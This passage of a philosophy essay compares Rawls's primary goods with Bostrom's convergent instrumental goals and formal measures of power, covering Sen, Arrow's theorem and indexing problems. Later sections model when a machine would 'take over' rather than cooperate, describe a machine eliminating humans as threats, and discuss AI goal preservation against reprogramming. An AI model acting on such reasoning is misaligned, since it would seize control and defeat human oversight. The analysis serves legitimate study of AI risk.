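We could exclude tubas by requiring an improvement for every plan, but this would also exclude money, since the convent plan gains nothing from it. The phrase "most plans" gives the right answer in both cases, but it needs some way of counting plans. If we divide the bakery plan into one plan for each kind of bread, the proportion of plans that benefit from an oven goes up, although nothing about ovens has changed. (Thorstad's Dreamland caused the same trouble for counting states.)

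Rawls allows the parties to know general facts about human life, including that people normally need money and seldom need tubas. This is a claim about people in general, and there is evidence for it. A party could infer from it what she herself will probably want only by assuming that she is equally likely to be any of these people, and Rawls rejects that assumption. He can still use "most" to decide which goods belong on the list, and dominance to explain why the party wants more of each. But the list then depends on what people are like, so it is not a list for arbitrary agents.

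Dominance also leaves many bundles unranked. Suppose the stranger could arrive with one unit of money and a letter of introduction to the town's leading families. Her chances would be 0.95 for the convent and 0.95 for the bakery, but only 0.4 for finding her brother, who did not move in those circles. This bundle and two units of money each dominate one unit of money alone, but neither dominates the other. The bundle with the letter ranks higher by POWER because its average is 0.77, against 0.73 for two units of money. A party who used maximin across her possible plans would choose the two units of money, because their worst case is 0.6, against 0.4 with the letter. Rawls, however, applies maximin to social positions, not to plans of life.

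Tarsney proves that a more sophisticated measure of power won't remove the difficulty. In the three-city version of the proof, a traveller compares two tickets. One lets her rule out a city and gives her an equal chance of going to each of the other two. The other lets her name a city, and takes her there with probability 3/5 and to each of the others with probability 1/5.

If she would be delighted with two of the cities and miserable in the third, the first ticket has an expected utility of 1 and the second has 4/5. If she would be delighted with only one of them, the expected utilities are 1/2 and 3/5, so the second ticket is better. The right choice depends on whether she is easy or hard to please, which the veil also conceals.

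### Sen's objection

So far, we have assumed that everyone with two units of money has the same chances. The economist Amartya Sen attacked this assumption in his Stanford lecture *Equality of What?* (1979). He asks how different theories would treat a disabled man who gets less happiness than other people from any given income.

A utilitarian may give a disabled man less money than others, because each extra pound produces more happiness for someone who is easily pleased. A theory that aims to equalise people's total happiness would give him more, but not if he is already as happy as anyone else because he has a cheerful temperament or expects a reward in the afterlife. Rawls's difference principle gives him neither more nor less because of his disability, since he has the same rights and income as other people.

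Sen thinks that the disabled person still has a claim to help, and that none of these theories can explain why. The person lacks the ability to move about, which Sen calls a basic capability, meaning the ability to do a certain basic thing. His other examples are being able to meet one's nutritional needs, to be clothed and sheltered, and to take part in community life.

The objection extends beyond disability, because people's needs also vary with health, climate, location, working conditions and even body size, since larger people need more food and cloth. Sen says Rawls's theory has an element of "fetishism" because it treats goods as if they were advantages in themselves. He thinks advantage is a relationship between a person and goods, and that people differ a good deal in how well they can convert the same goods into capabilities.

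Formally, the option set depends on the person as well as the bundle. It is O(g, c), where c stands for the characteristics that affect what someone can do with her goods. Suppose the stranger uses a wheelchair, the town is full of steps, and getting around uses up one of her two units. She can then do what a walker could do with one unit, so her chances are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. She has the same index of primary goods as a walker with two units, but her average chance of success is 0.53 instead of 0.73.

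Some of these characteristics, such as health and intelligence, are the natural primary goods that Rawls left out of his comparisons.

### Inputs and outputs

Sen's objection also shows why primary goods and POWER cannot be the same thing. Primary goods are inputs that, together with a person's body, skills and surroundings, determine the person's options. POWER measures the output, which is how well an agent could do given everything that affects its options. A machine's state, as Turner and colleagues define it, includes any damage to its wheels. Two robots with equal energy have different POWER if only one can climb stairs.

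POWER is therefore closer to Sen's capabilities than to Rawls's goods. Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals matches primary goods better, though it includes more than Rawls's index. Resources are inputs in Rawls's sense, but cognitive enhancement and better technology are ways of getting more out of resources. They correspond to the differences between people that Sen complained Rawls had ignored.

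Expensive tastes, however, don't give anyone a claim to a larger income under either POWER or an index of primary goods. The man who is miserable without expensive wine has the same POWER as his neighbour who likes beans if they have the same income, health and skills, because POWER is averaged over all the goals that either of them might have had, whatever their actual goals are. Sen counts it in Rawls's favour that his theory avoids subsidising people who need champagne and caviar to be as happy as everyone else.

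POWER also differs from Sen's basic capabilities, which are a short list of things people should be able to do. The average counts being able to feed oneself and being able to arrange pebbles in a particular pattern equally, unless the goal distribution weights them differently. Sen's later view may be closer to POWER. According to the London Review of Books' *Freer than Others*, he came to think that the most basic kind of equality is equality of freedom itself, and that primary goods are only means. But an average over every possible goal is still a very thin notion of freedom, and even Arrow's version averages only over preferences a person might actually have.

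### Rawls's reply

Rawls thought that "hard cases" such as severe disability could distract us by directing our pity towards people distant from us. Sen replied that hard cases exist, and that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. Rawls partly conceded the point in his 1982 essay in Sen and Williams, where he wrote that an index of basic capabilities might be an "essential complement" to primary goods when a society deals with special medical and health needs.

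However, Rawls thought a theory of justice should begin with citizens who can cooperate normally over a complete life, and take up harder cases later. Even these citizens fall ill and have accidents, but a legislature can decide how much to spend on their care once it knows how often this happens, so the parties in the original position don't need to settle every detail of the index in advance. Rawls admitted that the idea of primary goods may have to be abandoned if this approach fails for ordinary illness. If it works, it may extend to the harder cases.

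In later work, Rawls denied that primary goods ignore capabilities, because he had based the list on the two moral powers, which are themselves basic capabilities. On this view, Rawls and Sen agree that goods matter because of what people can do with them. *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?* reports that Sen saw his approach as compatible with Rawls's later theory and thought that capabilities were best incorporated within the primary goods.

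This is a good answer to the charge of fetishism, but it doesn't fully answer the point about conversion. In the town with the steps, a legislature can restore the wheelchair user's chances by paying for her transport, but it can't learn that she needs this from her index of primary goods, which is the same as everyone else's. Lowry (2018), in *Sen's Capability Critique*, argues more generally that a theory has to be able to recognize an inequality before it can help us decide whether the inequality is unfair. An answer about illness and accident also doesn't help the large man who is healthy but needs more to eat.

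Rawls's stronger argument is that citizens need a measure they can all check, such as legal rights and incomes. Working out one citizen's POWER would mean finding the best she could do under every goal in the distribution, which is possible for a robot in a small grid but impractical for a baker. Sen's list is much easier to apply, but somebody has to decide which capabilities belong on it, and people with different ways of life may disagree. Lowry argues in *Beyond Equality of What* that liberal theory can't respond adequately to Sen while remaining neutral, in the conventional sense, between people's ends.

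Rawls could therefore concede that the output is what matters and still prefer to distribute the inputs. A government that did this would have figures on income and rights, but it would also have to check some outputs directly, such as whether a citizen in a wheelchair can get into the town hall.

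## Can all-purpose means be added up into a single quantity?

To apply the difference principle, a government has to decide which citizens are least advantaged. Separate figures for each primary good don't settle that if one group has more money and another has more authority. Predicting what an AI will do raises a similar problem. If one option would give it more energy and another would give it better information, we can't use "it will seek power" to predict its choice until we know which option offers more power. Anything built to maximise people's means, whether a tax system or an AI, also needs a single quantity to maximise.

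### Rawls's shortcuts

Rawls knew he needed weights for the primary goods, and in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* he tried to use as few as possible. In a just society everyone has the same basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and these take priority over everything else, so the comparison can leave them out. Only two kinds of goods still vary between citizens: the powers that go with positions of authority, and income and wealth. Rawls doesn't need exact scores for the better-off, only to be sure that they are better off. This is often easy because they have more of both.

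The remaining problem is how to weight the goods for the least advantaged. Rawls suggests asking which combination of goods it would be rational to prefer from the standpoint of a representative member of this group. He admits that this relies on "intuitive estimates".

Wolff (2013), in *The Indexing Problem Part One*, calls this treatment of the index "arbitrary in the extreme", starting with the priority of liberty, which Wolff thinks Rawls barely justifies. Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, reads the priority as an empirical claim that people above a certain level of wealth would not give up any liberty for more income, and leaves readers to decide how far to rely on it. Rawls later gives the priority a firmer basis by appealing to the two moral powers, but this doesn't show how to weigh income against authority.

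The last shortcut, using the weights of the least advantaged group, can also be circular. Suppose bakers have five units of money and one of authority, while unpaid magistrates have one unit of money and five of authority. Bakers value a unit of money three times as much as a unit of authority, and the reverse is true for magistrates. By the bakers' weights, the bakers score 3 × 5 + 1 = 16 and the magistrates score 3 × 1 + 5 = 8, so the magistrates are the least advantaged and we should use their weights. But by the magistrates' weights, the magistrates score 16 and the bakers 8, so the bakers are the least advantaged and we should use the bakers' weights instead.

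### Goods as voters

Arrow argued that if there is more than one primary good, weighing them against each other is in principle as difficult as comparing people's satisfactions, the problem primary goods were supposed to avoid. His example is a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 worth of treatment a year to be anywhere near as safe from bleeding as other people. If an equal income doesn't make this person equal, health has to go on the list of primary goods. Somebody must then decide how much wealth makes up for how much ill health, and people have different preferences about that.

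Perhaps an index could do without weights and use only which group has more of each good. The obvious rule is to rank one group above another if it has more of most goods. Suppose three groups compare as follows.

| Good | Most | Middle | Least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Shop assistants | Farmhands | Night guards |
| Authority | Farmhands | Night guards | Shop assistants |
| Social bases of self-respect | Night guards | Shop assistants | Farmhands |

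Shop assistants do better than farmhands on two of the three goods, farmhands do better than night guards on two, and night guards do better than shop assistants on two. Each group is worse off than exactly one of the others, so the rule doesn't pick out a least advantaged group.

A theorem that Arrow published in 1951 implies that a cleverer rule of the same kind won't help. It concerns voters who may rank three or more candidates in any order, and a method for combining their ballots that meets three conditions:

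- It always produces a complete and consistent ranking.
- It puts one candidate above another whenever every voter does.
- It ranks any two candidates using only the voters' rankings of those two.

Arrow proved that any such method follows one of the voters whenever that voter has a preference. The same reasoning applies if primary goods replace voters and social positions replace candidates, so that a ranking of positions by income is one ballot and a ranking by authority is another. An index that meets the same conditions must rank positions by a single good, and the other goods can at most break ties. Charles Plott used the methods of social choice theory in an impossibility result for Rawls's theory, published in 1978.

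Rawls accepts an index like this when the dominant good is liberty. But if the dominant good were income, one extra dollar a year would outweigh any loss of authority, which is hard to believe. We can avoid this result if the index also considers how much more of a good someone has. But then we have to decide how much income makes up for a given loss of authority, so we need weights again.

### Whose weights?

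In 1990, the philosopher Richard Arneson posed a dilemma about these weights, which Fleurbaey (2006) tries to resolve in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*. If the government uses the same weights for everybody, a magistrate can complain that it is judging her life by a baker's idea of a good life. If it uses each person's own weights, it is measuring how well people do by their own standards, which is close to the satisfaction that Rawls refused to measure.

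It might seem that we can at least say that someone with more of every good is better off. Surprisingly, this conflicts with another principle that is hard to reject, which is that people are better off with a bundle they prefer. Fleurbaey credits the discovery to Allan Gibbard and others, and proves a general version. The bakers and magistrates show how the conflict arises:

1. A baker with 2 units of money and 6 of authority is better off than a magistrate with 1 and 5, because the baker has more of both.
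2. The magistrate is better off with 1 and 5 than with 6 and 2, because that is the bundle she prefers.
3. A magistrate with 6 and 2 is better off than a baker with 5 and 1, because the magistrate has more of both.
4. The baker is better off with 5 and 1 than with 2 and 6, because that is the bundle she prefers.

Together, these steps imply that a baker with 2 and 6 is better off than she is with the same 2 and 6. This contradiction comes from the first and third steps. A person can have more of everything and still have it in the wrong proportions for the life she wants.

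A party in Rawls's original position avoids this problem because she compares bundles only for herself, one possible plan at a time, but a government faces it because it has to compare people who already have different plans. Fleurbaey also shows that the same conflict arises when we compare option sets instead of bundles of goods, so measuring people's power or capabilities would not avoid it.

One response is to give up on a complete index. Gibbard's *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* reformulates Rawls's principle using a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities. Leaving some pairs unranked, as a partial ordering does, is more honest, but if the two groups at the bottom can't be ranked against each other, the government still doesn't know which to help first.

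Fleurbaey prefers methods that use people's own preferences without comparing their happiness. One such method fixes a reference bundle and finds the multiple of it that each person would consider just as good as what they have. Suppose the reference bundle is one unit of money and one of authority. A baker who has 5 units of money and 1 of authority, and values money three times as much as authority, would find four bundles just as good, since 3 × 5 + 1 = 3 × 4 + 4 = 16. So would a magistrate who has 1 unit of money and 5 of authority, and values authority three times as much as money. By this method, the two are equally well off.

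This is an alternative to both sides of Arneson's dilemma, but who counts as worse off depends on the reference bundle. Suppose it contains two units of money for each unit of authority. The baker would settle for about 2.3 of these bundles and the magistrate for 3.2, so the baker counts as worse off. A bundle with more authority than money would reverse the result. Fairness may give us a reason to choose a particular bundle, such as an equal share of whatever there is to distribute, but that choice is a moral judgement that favours some ways of life over others.

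### Counting options

A more drastic way to stay neutral is to ignore what people want and look only at how much choice they have. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, propose three axioms for ranking sets of options in this way. Applied to train and plane tickets, they are roughly as follows:

- Two tickets that each offer only one city give equal freedom, since neither gives any choice.
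- A ticket to either of two cities gives more freedom than a ticket to just one of them.
- Adding the same new city to two tickets doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu prove that anyone who accepts these axioms has to rank sets by counting the options in them. By the first axiom, a ticket to Amsterdam ties with a ticket to Bangkok. If we add Cardiff to both, the third axiom implies that a ticket to Amsterdam or Cardiff ties with one to Bangkok or Cardiff. Swapping one city at a time shows that any two tickets to the same number of cities tie. And since a ticket to Amsterdam or Bangkok beats one to Amsterdam alone, adding Cardiff to both shows that three cities beat two. The same argument works for any number of cities.

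Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle". One objection is that it ignores quality, so a choice of three prisons counts as more freedom than a choice of two holidays. Ignoring quality may be tolerable if we want to measure only freedom. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, note that someone might sensibly think two single options offer equal freedom even though one is better.

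Counting is harder to defend when options are similar. It implies that a ticket valid on either the 8:00 or the 8:05 train to Amsterdam gives as much freedom as a ticket to either Amsterdam or Bangkok. This result comes largely from the third axiom. A ticket for the 8:00 to Amsterdam ranks equally with a ticket to Bangkok, and the axiom keeps them equal when the 8:05 is added to both, even though only the second traveller gains a choice worth having.

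The simplest version of POWER also reduces to counting, because its value, k/(k + 1), depends only on k, the number of final states the agent can choose from. Thorstad's Dreamland, which has many states of counting sheep, raises the same problem as the 8:05 train on a much larger scale.

Economists have proposed several repairs. Barberà and colleagues describe one rule that ranks sets by their best option and counts options only to break ties, and another that counts first and uses the best option to break ties. Nehring and Puppe (1999), in *On the multi-preference approach to evaluating opportunities*, build on Kreps's theorem and represent the value of a set using several preferences. On an approach like this, the 8:05 adds nothing if it isn't the better train under any of those preferences. These repairs are sensible, but they all need some information about what people want, or might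 want, and counting was meant to avoid needing that information.

### Removing the worst or boosting the best

A measure of power might predict what agents will choose even if it is a poor measure of freedom. But Tarsney proved that no complete ranking can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown, as the traveller's choice between two tickets in the previous section illustrated.

The same kind of choice causes a problem with four possible outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can remove any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. The table gives the highest expected utility that different agents can get.

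| Agent | Remove one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Content with any outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Content with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first agent dislikes only one outcome and mainly wants protection from it, while the second likes only one and mainly wants a better chance of getting it. An agent with less extreme goals will choose to remove an outcome if it values its second and third choices together more than its best and worst together.

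Tarsney's conditions are met by one goal distribution in which nearly every agent is easy to please and by another in which nearly every agent is hard to please. The ability to remove an outcome gives more power to agents from the first distribution than the ability to boost one, and the reverse is true for agents from the second. Any single measure will therefore be wrong about at least one of these groups, and a measure that counts the two abilities as equal will be wrong about both.

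This happens with a measure that Tarsney mentions, which is the highest probability the agent could give to a set of outcomes, averaged over all sets. Both situations score 31/48, or about 0.65. Averaging over goals, as POWER does, also gives a tie if the value of each outcome is an independent draw between 0 and 1, with an expected utility of 0.6 in both situations. But if we square all the values, so that very good outcomes become rarer, the averages are 0.42 for removing an outcome and 0.44 for boosting one. Squaring the values changes our assumptions about the agent's goals but doesn't change what the agent can do.

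Rawls's index depends on the same kind of assumption. Legal protection against eviction mainly prevents something bad, while a higher income mainly improves someone's chances of getting what they want most. A person who would be content with most kinds of life has more reason to care about the protection, and a person with one consuming ambition has more reason to care about the income. Anyone who sets the weights therefore assumes something about how many people are of each type or which type matters more.

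The problem disappears when power is absolute. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would do at least as well as in any other situation, whatever it wanted, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The incompleteness therefore matters less for predicting the behavior of an AI that has a good chance of such power than it does in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals, and where seeking power is risky and may rule out a quiet private life.

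### Is a rough index good enough?

Rawls never claimed to have an exact measure. In the 1982 essay, which Fleurbaey quotes, he concedes that an index of primary goods may look like "ad hoc patchwork" to an economist. He replies that constructing the index is "a moral and practical problem", and that its purpose is not to measure some psychological attribute accurately.

Often a rough index is all we need. Amartya Sen recommends accepting only the comparisons that come out the same under every reasonable set of weights. Suppose porters have two units of money and one of authority, while magistrates have one unit of money and five of authority. Bakers clearly have more than porters. If a unit of money is worth one unit of authority, porters score 3 and magistrates score 6. If it is worth three, porters score 7 and magistrates score 8. Porters also score lower at every weight in between, so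 if the reasonable weights fall in this range, we can identify porters as the least advantaged without settling on one.

This is a good answer to the complaint that we can't compare anyone without an exact index, but it doesn't restore neutrality. The porters come out ahead of the magistrates if money has more than four times the weight of authority, and we can ignore that possibility only by assuming that such weights are unreasonable. Rawls came to accept that he needed a similar assumption. In *Political Liberalism*, as Fleurbaey notes, he supposes that all citizens need roughly the same kinds of primary goods for their plans, and adds that "without assumptions of this kind, the index problem is known to be insoluble".

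The assumption is fairly safe for human beings, because we know a lot about what people need. We could make rough predictions about machines in the same way if we knew enough about how they got their goals. Tarsney concludes that in many cases we need fairly substantive information of this sort, which the original argument for convergent instrumental goals was meant to work without.

A rough index is also less reliable as a target than as a way to identify who is badly off. Suppose the government values a unit of money at three units of authority, while the porters themselves value the two equally. This mistake does no harm when the government is identifying the least advantaged, because the porters come last either way. But the difference principle then requires it to raise the porters' score as far as possible. If it can give them either one more unit of money or two more units of authority,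 it will choose the money because that adds 3 to their score instead of 2, even though the porters would prefer the authority. It will repeat this mistake whenever it faces a similar choice, as would a machine that maximised the same index.

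## Where do the two ideas come apart?

Rawls's primary goods and Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals are both things that help with a very wide range of ends. Rawls uses his list to work out what citizens may fairly claim, while Bostrom uses his to predict what an AI will try to get. This accounts for some of the differences between the two ideas, but others would remain even if both lists served the same purpose.

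### Claims and forecasts

Bostrom's thesis predicts what capable machines will pursue, so it would be false if most of them turned out to ignore money and computing power. Rawls's primary goods are things citizens have a claim to, whether or not they pursue them. A widow who never applies for her pension still has a claim to it. Rawls can therefore keep income on his list even if most monks give theirs away, especially since he came to define primary goods by what citizens need. Nor does predicting that someone will pursue a thing give them a claim to it, as when we forecast that a pickpocket will go for a tourist's wallet.

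But Rawls also predicts that the imaginary parties in the original position would adopt his principles, given that they want more primary goods. He discusses real people who go too far in pursuing such things as well. The evil man, in his account, wants unjust power because he delights in humiliating others, and the bad man wants it because he enjoys mastery and acclaim. The unjust man wants it only as a means to things like wealth and security, which Rawls considers legitimate aims within limits.

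Omohundro's chess robot resembles Rawls's unjust man. It robs banks only to pay for chess tutors, and has no desire for mastery for its own sake. Rawls could therefore accept Bostrom's warning without changing his theory. The wants that help to justify a citizen's claim to a fair share can also lead someone to take more, and those wants don't determine how much is fair.

### Any goal, or any permissible plan?

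Rawls believes that human good is made up of many different ends, and his parties assume they will have more than one. Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of possible goals, including calculating the digits of pi for ever. Rawls concedes that devoting oneself to a single end does not strictly violate the principles of rational choice, so he and Bostrom agree that an agent could be skilled at choosing means and still do this. But Rawls thinks such devotion "strikes us as irrational, or more likely as mad", and he calls it fanatical and inhuman when the end is something definite such as political power or material wealth.

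Rawls leaves out some goals because they are unjust rather than rare, so we could not capture this difference just by using one goal distribution for machines and another for citizens. Suppose that seven in ten people in a town want to run shops and three in ten want to dominate their neighbours. A network of informers would be useful to the second group. Someone predicting what the townspeople will do should give the wish to dominate a weight of 0.3, but someone listing primary goods should give it no weight, even if nine in ten people had it. Rawls's weights therefore depend on a moral judgement that a survey of people's goals could not supply.

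Rawls also declines to look for principles that would hold in every possible world. He says this would turn moral philosophy into "the ethics of creation", the study of how an all-powerful deity might choose which world to make. His list of primary goods rests on facts about human beings, so a machine with no use for income is not a counterexample to it. For the same reason, we can learn little about such a machine from the list.

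### The two lists side by side

One way to compare the lists is to imagine an agent alone on a planet and ask which of Rawls's goods it could have.

| Primary good | Closest goal on Bostrom's list | Could a lone agent have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Basic liberties | Self-preservation, for liberties such as freedom from arbitrary arrest | No, since they are protections against other people |
| Freedom of movement and choice of occupation | None | It could go anywhere, but would have no jobs to choose between |
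| Powers and prerogatives of offices | None | No, since an office needs an institution and people who recognise it |
| Income and wealth | Resource acquisition | It could have materials and energy, but not income |
| Social bases of self-respect | None | No |
| Natural goods such as health and intelligence, which Rawls leaves out of his index | Self-preservation and cognitive enhancement | Yes |

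The closest match on the list of social goods is between wealth and resources, but even this is loose. Money is useful because other people accept it, and on an empty planet a million dollars in banknotes is a small amount of fuel. (Freedom of movement would match better if we added "keeping one's options open", which Tarsney mentions among the other goals that people have proposed as convergent.)

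Two of Bostrom's goals, technological perfection and goal-content integrity, are missing from the table. Rawls values better technology, but as part of the capital each generation passes on to the next, which includes techniques, skills and knowledge as well as factories and machines. Technology therefore belongs mainly to a society rather than to one citizen's share. Goal-content integrity has no counterpart among the primary goods and seems to conflict with one of Rawls's reasons for liberty.

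Of Rawls's primary goods, the social bases of self-respect are the hardest to match to anything on Bostrom's list. Rawls thinks that to have a sense of her own worth, a person needs a rational plan that makes interesting use of her abilities, and the appreciation of people she esteems and whose company she enjoys. One community that values what she does is normally enough. Without self-respect, Rawls says, nothing may seem worth doing, or we may lack the will to strive for the things we do value.

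This argument has the same form as Bostrom's, since it says that people with almost any plan will do badly if they become discouraged. But it depends on a fact about human motivation that doesn't apply to the chess robot, which can keep playing without anyone admiring its chess. A person also can't get this kind of esteem by force. A tyrant can make his courtiers praise his poetry, but their praise can't reassure him unless he respects their judgement and thinks they mean it.

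An agent can take resources, but its rights and self-respect depend on how others treat it. I can seize your land, for example, but my right to keep it consists in other people recognising that I may. This difference matters because most of Rawls's social goods would make no sense for an agent without neighbours, and Bostrom makes his strongest claims about such an agent. He calls it a "singleton", meaning a superintelligence that has no significant rivals and can settle policy for the whole world by itself.

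### Keeping one's ends or being able to change them

Bostrom's typical agent tries to preserve its final goals, whereas Rawls's citizens give priority to their freedom to revise theirs. In *Revisability and Rational Choice*, Buchanan (1975) used this freedom to defend Rawls against his early critics, arguing that people need liberty to form and revise their conceptions of the good in a rational and informed way.

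John Stuart Mill made a similar defence of liberty in *On Liberty*. As Buchanan reads him, Mill thought that people need liberty to discover by experiment what makes them happy, and that society is happier overall if everyone can do this. Buchanan's argument does not assume that people care mainly about happiness, or even about themselves. A woman whose only aim is to serve God may be mistaken about how to live, and she will find it harder to correct her mistakes if the law forbids her to read the scriptures of other religions.

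Suppose 100 novices enter a convent, and 80 of them would still choose this life if they knew all the relevant facts. If nobody may leave, those 80 end up with the life they would choose on reflection. Now suppose the novices may leave, and are free to read and talk to whomever they like. Of the 20 who entered by mistake, 10 discover this and leave for a life that suits them, but 4 of the other 80 also leave, wrongly. Now 76 + 10 = 86 have the life they would choose on reflection, so the freedom has helped. If 16 of the 80 had left wrongly, the total would have been 64 + 10 = 74, which is fewer than when nobody could leave.

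The argument therefore also has to assume that free and informed people tend to improve their ends when they revise them. Most liberals believe this, but the devout parent who regards doubt as a temptation does not. The argument does have one advantage over a simple appeal to what people want. It allows that the freedom to leave could be useful even to a nun who feels certain she will never leave, because she may be wrong about her ends.

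Rawls judges a person's ends by what she would choose with full information and careful thought. Her present ends may fall short of that standard, so she has reason to keep them open to revision. The chess robot has no such reason, because it judges every change to its goals by the goals it has now. The disagreement is therefore about whether an agent can be mistaken about its final ends.

In practice the contrast is less sharp. Bostrom suggests that people may often be content to let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. He also describes people who knowingly change their ends. Someone deciding to have a child may predict that they will come to love it for its own sake, even if they don't especially like children now. And an agent might have the final goal of becoming compassionate, which it would fail to achieve if it kept its other goals unchanged.

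Rawls's citizens want to form and affirm their ends under free conditions, so they would resist brainwashing as firmly as the robot resists reprogramming. The citizens and the robot differ over revisions that an agent makes for itself, after learning something or thinking again.

### Is there such a thing as enough?

When Rawls discusses what one generation owes the next, he says that a just and good society does not have to wait for a high material standard of living. He thinks people want meaningful work in free association with others, which does not require great wealth. Beyond some point, he says, wealth is "more likely to be a positive hindrance", because it distracts people or tempts them into indulgence.

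Rawls requires each generation to save for later ones, at a rate that depends on how rich it already is, until society has enough capital to support just institutions and equal liberties. After that, justice requires no further saving, although people may save more for other reasons. The difference principle still applies within each generation. If one tax system would give the poorest citizens 20,000 a year and another 22,000, Rawls favours the second. But if 22,000 is enough to sustain just institutions, justice does not require anyone to give up part of it so that the poorest citizens in the next century can have 40,000.

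The remark about hindrance is hard to reconcile with Rawls's claim that a larger share cannot hurt because nobody has to accept it. A person who could calmly refuse any wealth beyond what was good for her would have no reason to fear temptation. Rawls's worry makes sense only if people sometimes accept what they would be better off refusing. A former drinker may avoid restaurants with a wine list for this reason. At high levels of wealth, Rawls's view of human nature therefore weakens his case for always preferring more.

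A machine calculating pi has no corresponding point at which it has enough. More matter and energy let it calculate more digits, and having more doesn't make it idle or frivolous. Even Bostrom's example of a machine built to make 32 paperclips always has some use for another resource, as long as it gives up nothing to acquire it.

Distribution is a problem only when more than one agent has a claim, so Rawls needs a principle for dividing things up and Bostrom's singleton does not. Whether an agent can have enough is a separate question, and the answer depends on its ends. Some people care very little about gaining more than a secure minimum, and machines could be like this too. How much an agent values more than that minimum also affects whether it would gamble its present share on an attempt to get everything.

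### Why does one premise lead to both cooperation and takeover?

Sharadin's explanation, that optimists such as Rawls had agents with roughly human goals in mind, is incomplete, because whether an agent cooperates seems to depend at least as much on its situation as on its goals. Rawls's parties agree to cooperate even though they do not know their own goals and take no interest in one another's interests. In Bostrom's example, the machine calculating pi cooperates with people in one situation and turns against them in another, although its goal stays the same.

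Rawls has in mind what he calls the "circumstances of justice", the normal conditions under which cooperation is both possible and necessary. He takes most of this account from Hume. Many people live in the same territory at the same time, and their physical and mental powers are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest. Everyone is vulnerable to attack, and others can block anyone's plans by joining forces. Resources are moderately scarce, so there is too little for everyone to have all they want but enough to make cooperation worthwhile. People also have different plans of life and make conflicting claims. Rawls says disputes about justice would not arise in a community of saints who all served one clearly defined ideal.

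Bostrom's singleton is outside these circumstances because it can dominate everyone else. An agent's chance of gaining such control affects whether it will cooperate. Suppose an agent that maximises expected utility gets utility 1 from controlling everything, 0 from trying and failing to take control, and c from cooperating. If its chance of success is p, trying has an expected utility of p, so it will try only if p is greater than c.

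| Agent | Chance of success (p) | Value of cooperating (c) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious person among equals | 0.05 | 0.40 | Cooperate |
| Ambitious machine without rivals | 0.99 | 0.40 | Take over |
| Easily satisfied machine with some rivals | 0.90 | 0.95 | Cooperate |

All three agents would prefer to have more power if it required no sacrifice. Tarsney similarly expects most agents to find absolute or nearly absolute power tempting, except when their prospects are already very good without it or when seeking it would require a great sacrifice. So the premise that more means are useful supports neither conclusion unless we also consider the chance of success and the value of the alternative.

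#### Hobbes's warning about equals

Rough equality alone doesn't produce cooperation, however. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes starts from much the same facts as Rawls and argues that they lead to war. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by trickery or joining with others. Because people are nearly equal in ability, they have equal hopes of getting what they want, and when two of them want something they can't both have, they become enemies.

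The insecurity that Hobbes describes in chapter 11 makes this worse. Someone content with one field may still want to control the next valley if an attack could come from there. Her neighbours then have more reason to arm themselves, which gives her more reason to expand, even though each may seek power only to keep what she has.

The same reasoning could apply to a machine with a modest goal. Bostrom says that a machine calculating pi would often have reason to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goals, and that humans might be such threats. This danger is different from that of a machine that wants unlimited matter and energy, and it calls for a different remedy. Sharadin suggests giving every AI a basic income, which would provide it with resources but make it secure only if it could rely on the income continuing. A machine that expects its owners to cut off its electricity next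 year has Hobbes's reason to seek power now, even if they supply plenty today.

Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign strong enough to enforce agreements. Rawls deals with the problem partly by assuming that his parties know they all have a capacity for a sense of justice and can rely on one another to follow whatever principles they choose. They must also consider whether people who live under those principles would come to support them. Rawls therefore needs trust to get from equality and scarcity to cooperation, and Hobbes thought people would lack that trust without a common power to keep them in awe.

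#### Bargaining from strength

A peace between equals can be unjust. Rawls discusses an example from the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite in which two neighbours, Matthew and Luke, have to divide their evenings between Matthew's trumpet and Luke's piano. Matthew would rather they both played at once than neither played, while Luke would rather have silence. This gives Matthew the stronger threat, so Braithwaite's bargaining method awards him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls thinks something has clearly gone wrong. If Matthew played the drums and did not care whether Luke played too, the same method would let him drum whenever he liked.

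The veil of ignorance removes this advantage, because parties who do not know whether they are Matthew or Luke cannot bargain from strength. But a superintelligence deciding how to use its power would know how strong it was. If it wanted only to increase its means, it would have no reason to accept the terms it would have chosen behind the veil. To accept them, it would need a different kind of motive, something like a sense of justice.

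In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that we should treat them gently out of humanity, but that justice would place no restraint on us. If a superintelligence appeared, humans might be in the position of the weak creatures.

Rawls's theory gives two answers to this case. Rawls follows Hume in saying that without the circumstances of justice there would be no occasion for the virtue of justice. But he also holds that anyone with the two moral powers is entitled to be treated as a full and equal member of society, and being weak does not take those powers away. The second answer is much better for humans, but it would protect them only if the machine acted on it.

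### When one agent's power is another's loss

An agent can sometimes gain power without taking any from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any of them suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza, because each would be certain to get any toppings they suggested.

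This is possible because Tarsney measures what an agent can do given how others will actually respond. The result changes if we instead measure what each friend could achieve whatever the others did. If one friend can guarantee mushrooms even when the others object, nobody else can guarantee a pizza without mushrooms. Tarsney suggests that when agents want different things and will not defer, power must be at least partly rivalrous, meaning that one agent can have more only if another has less. The exact conditions are still an open question.

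The friends could also order separate pizzas, and each would then have complete control over her own. Rawls's basic liberties work in roughly this way. Each citizen decides what religion to practise but can't decide for anyone else, so all of them can have the same liberty in full.

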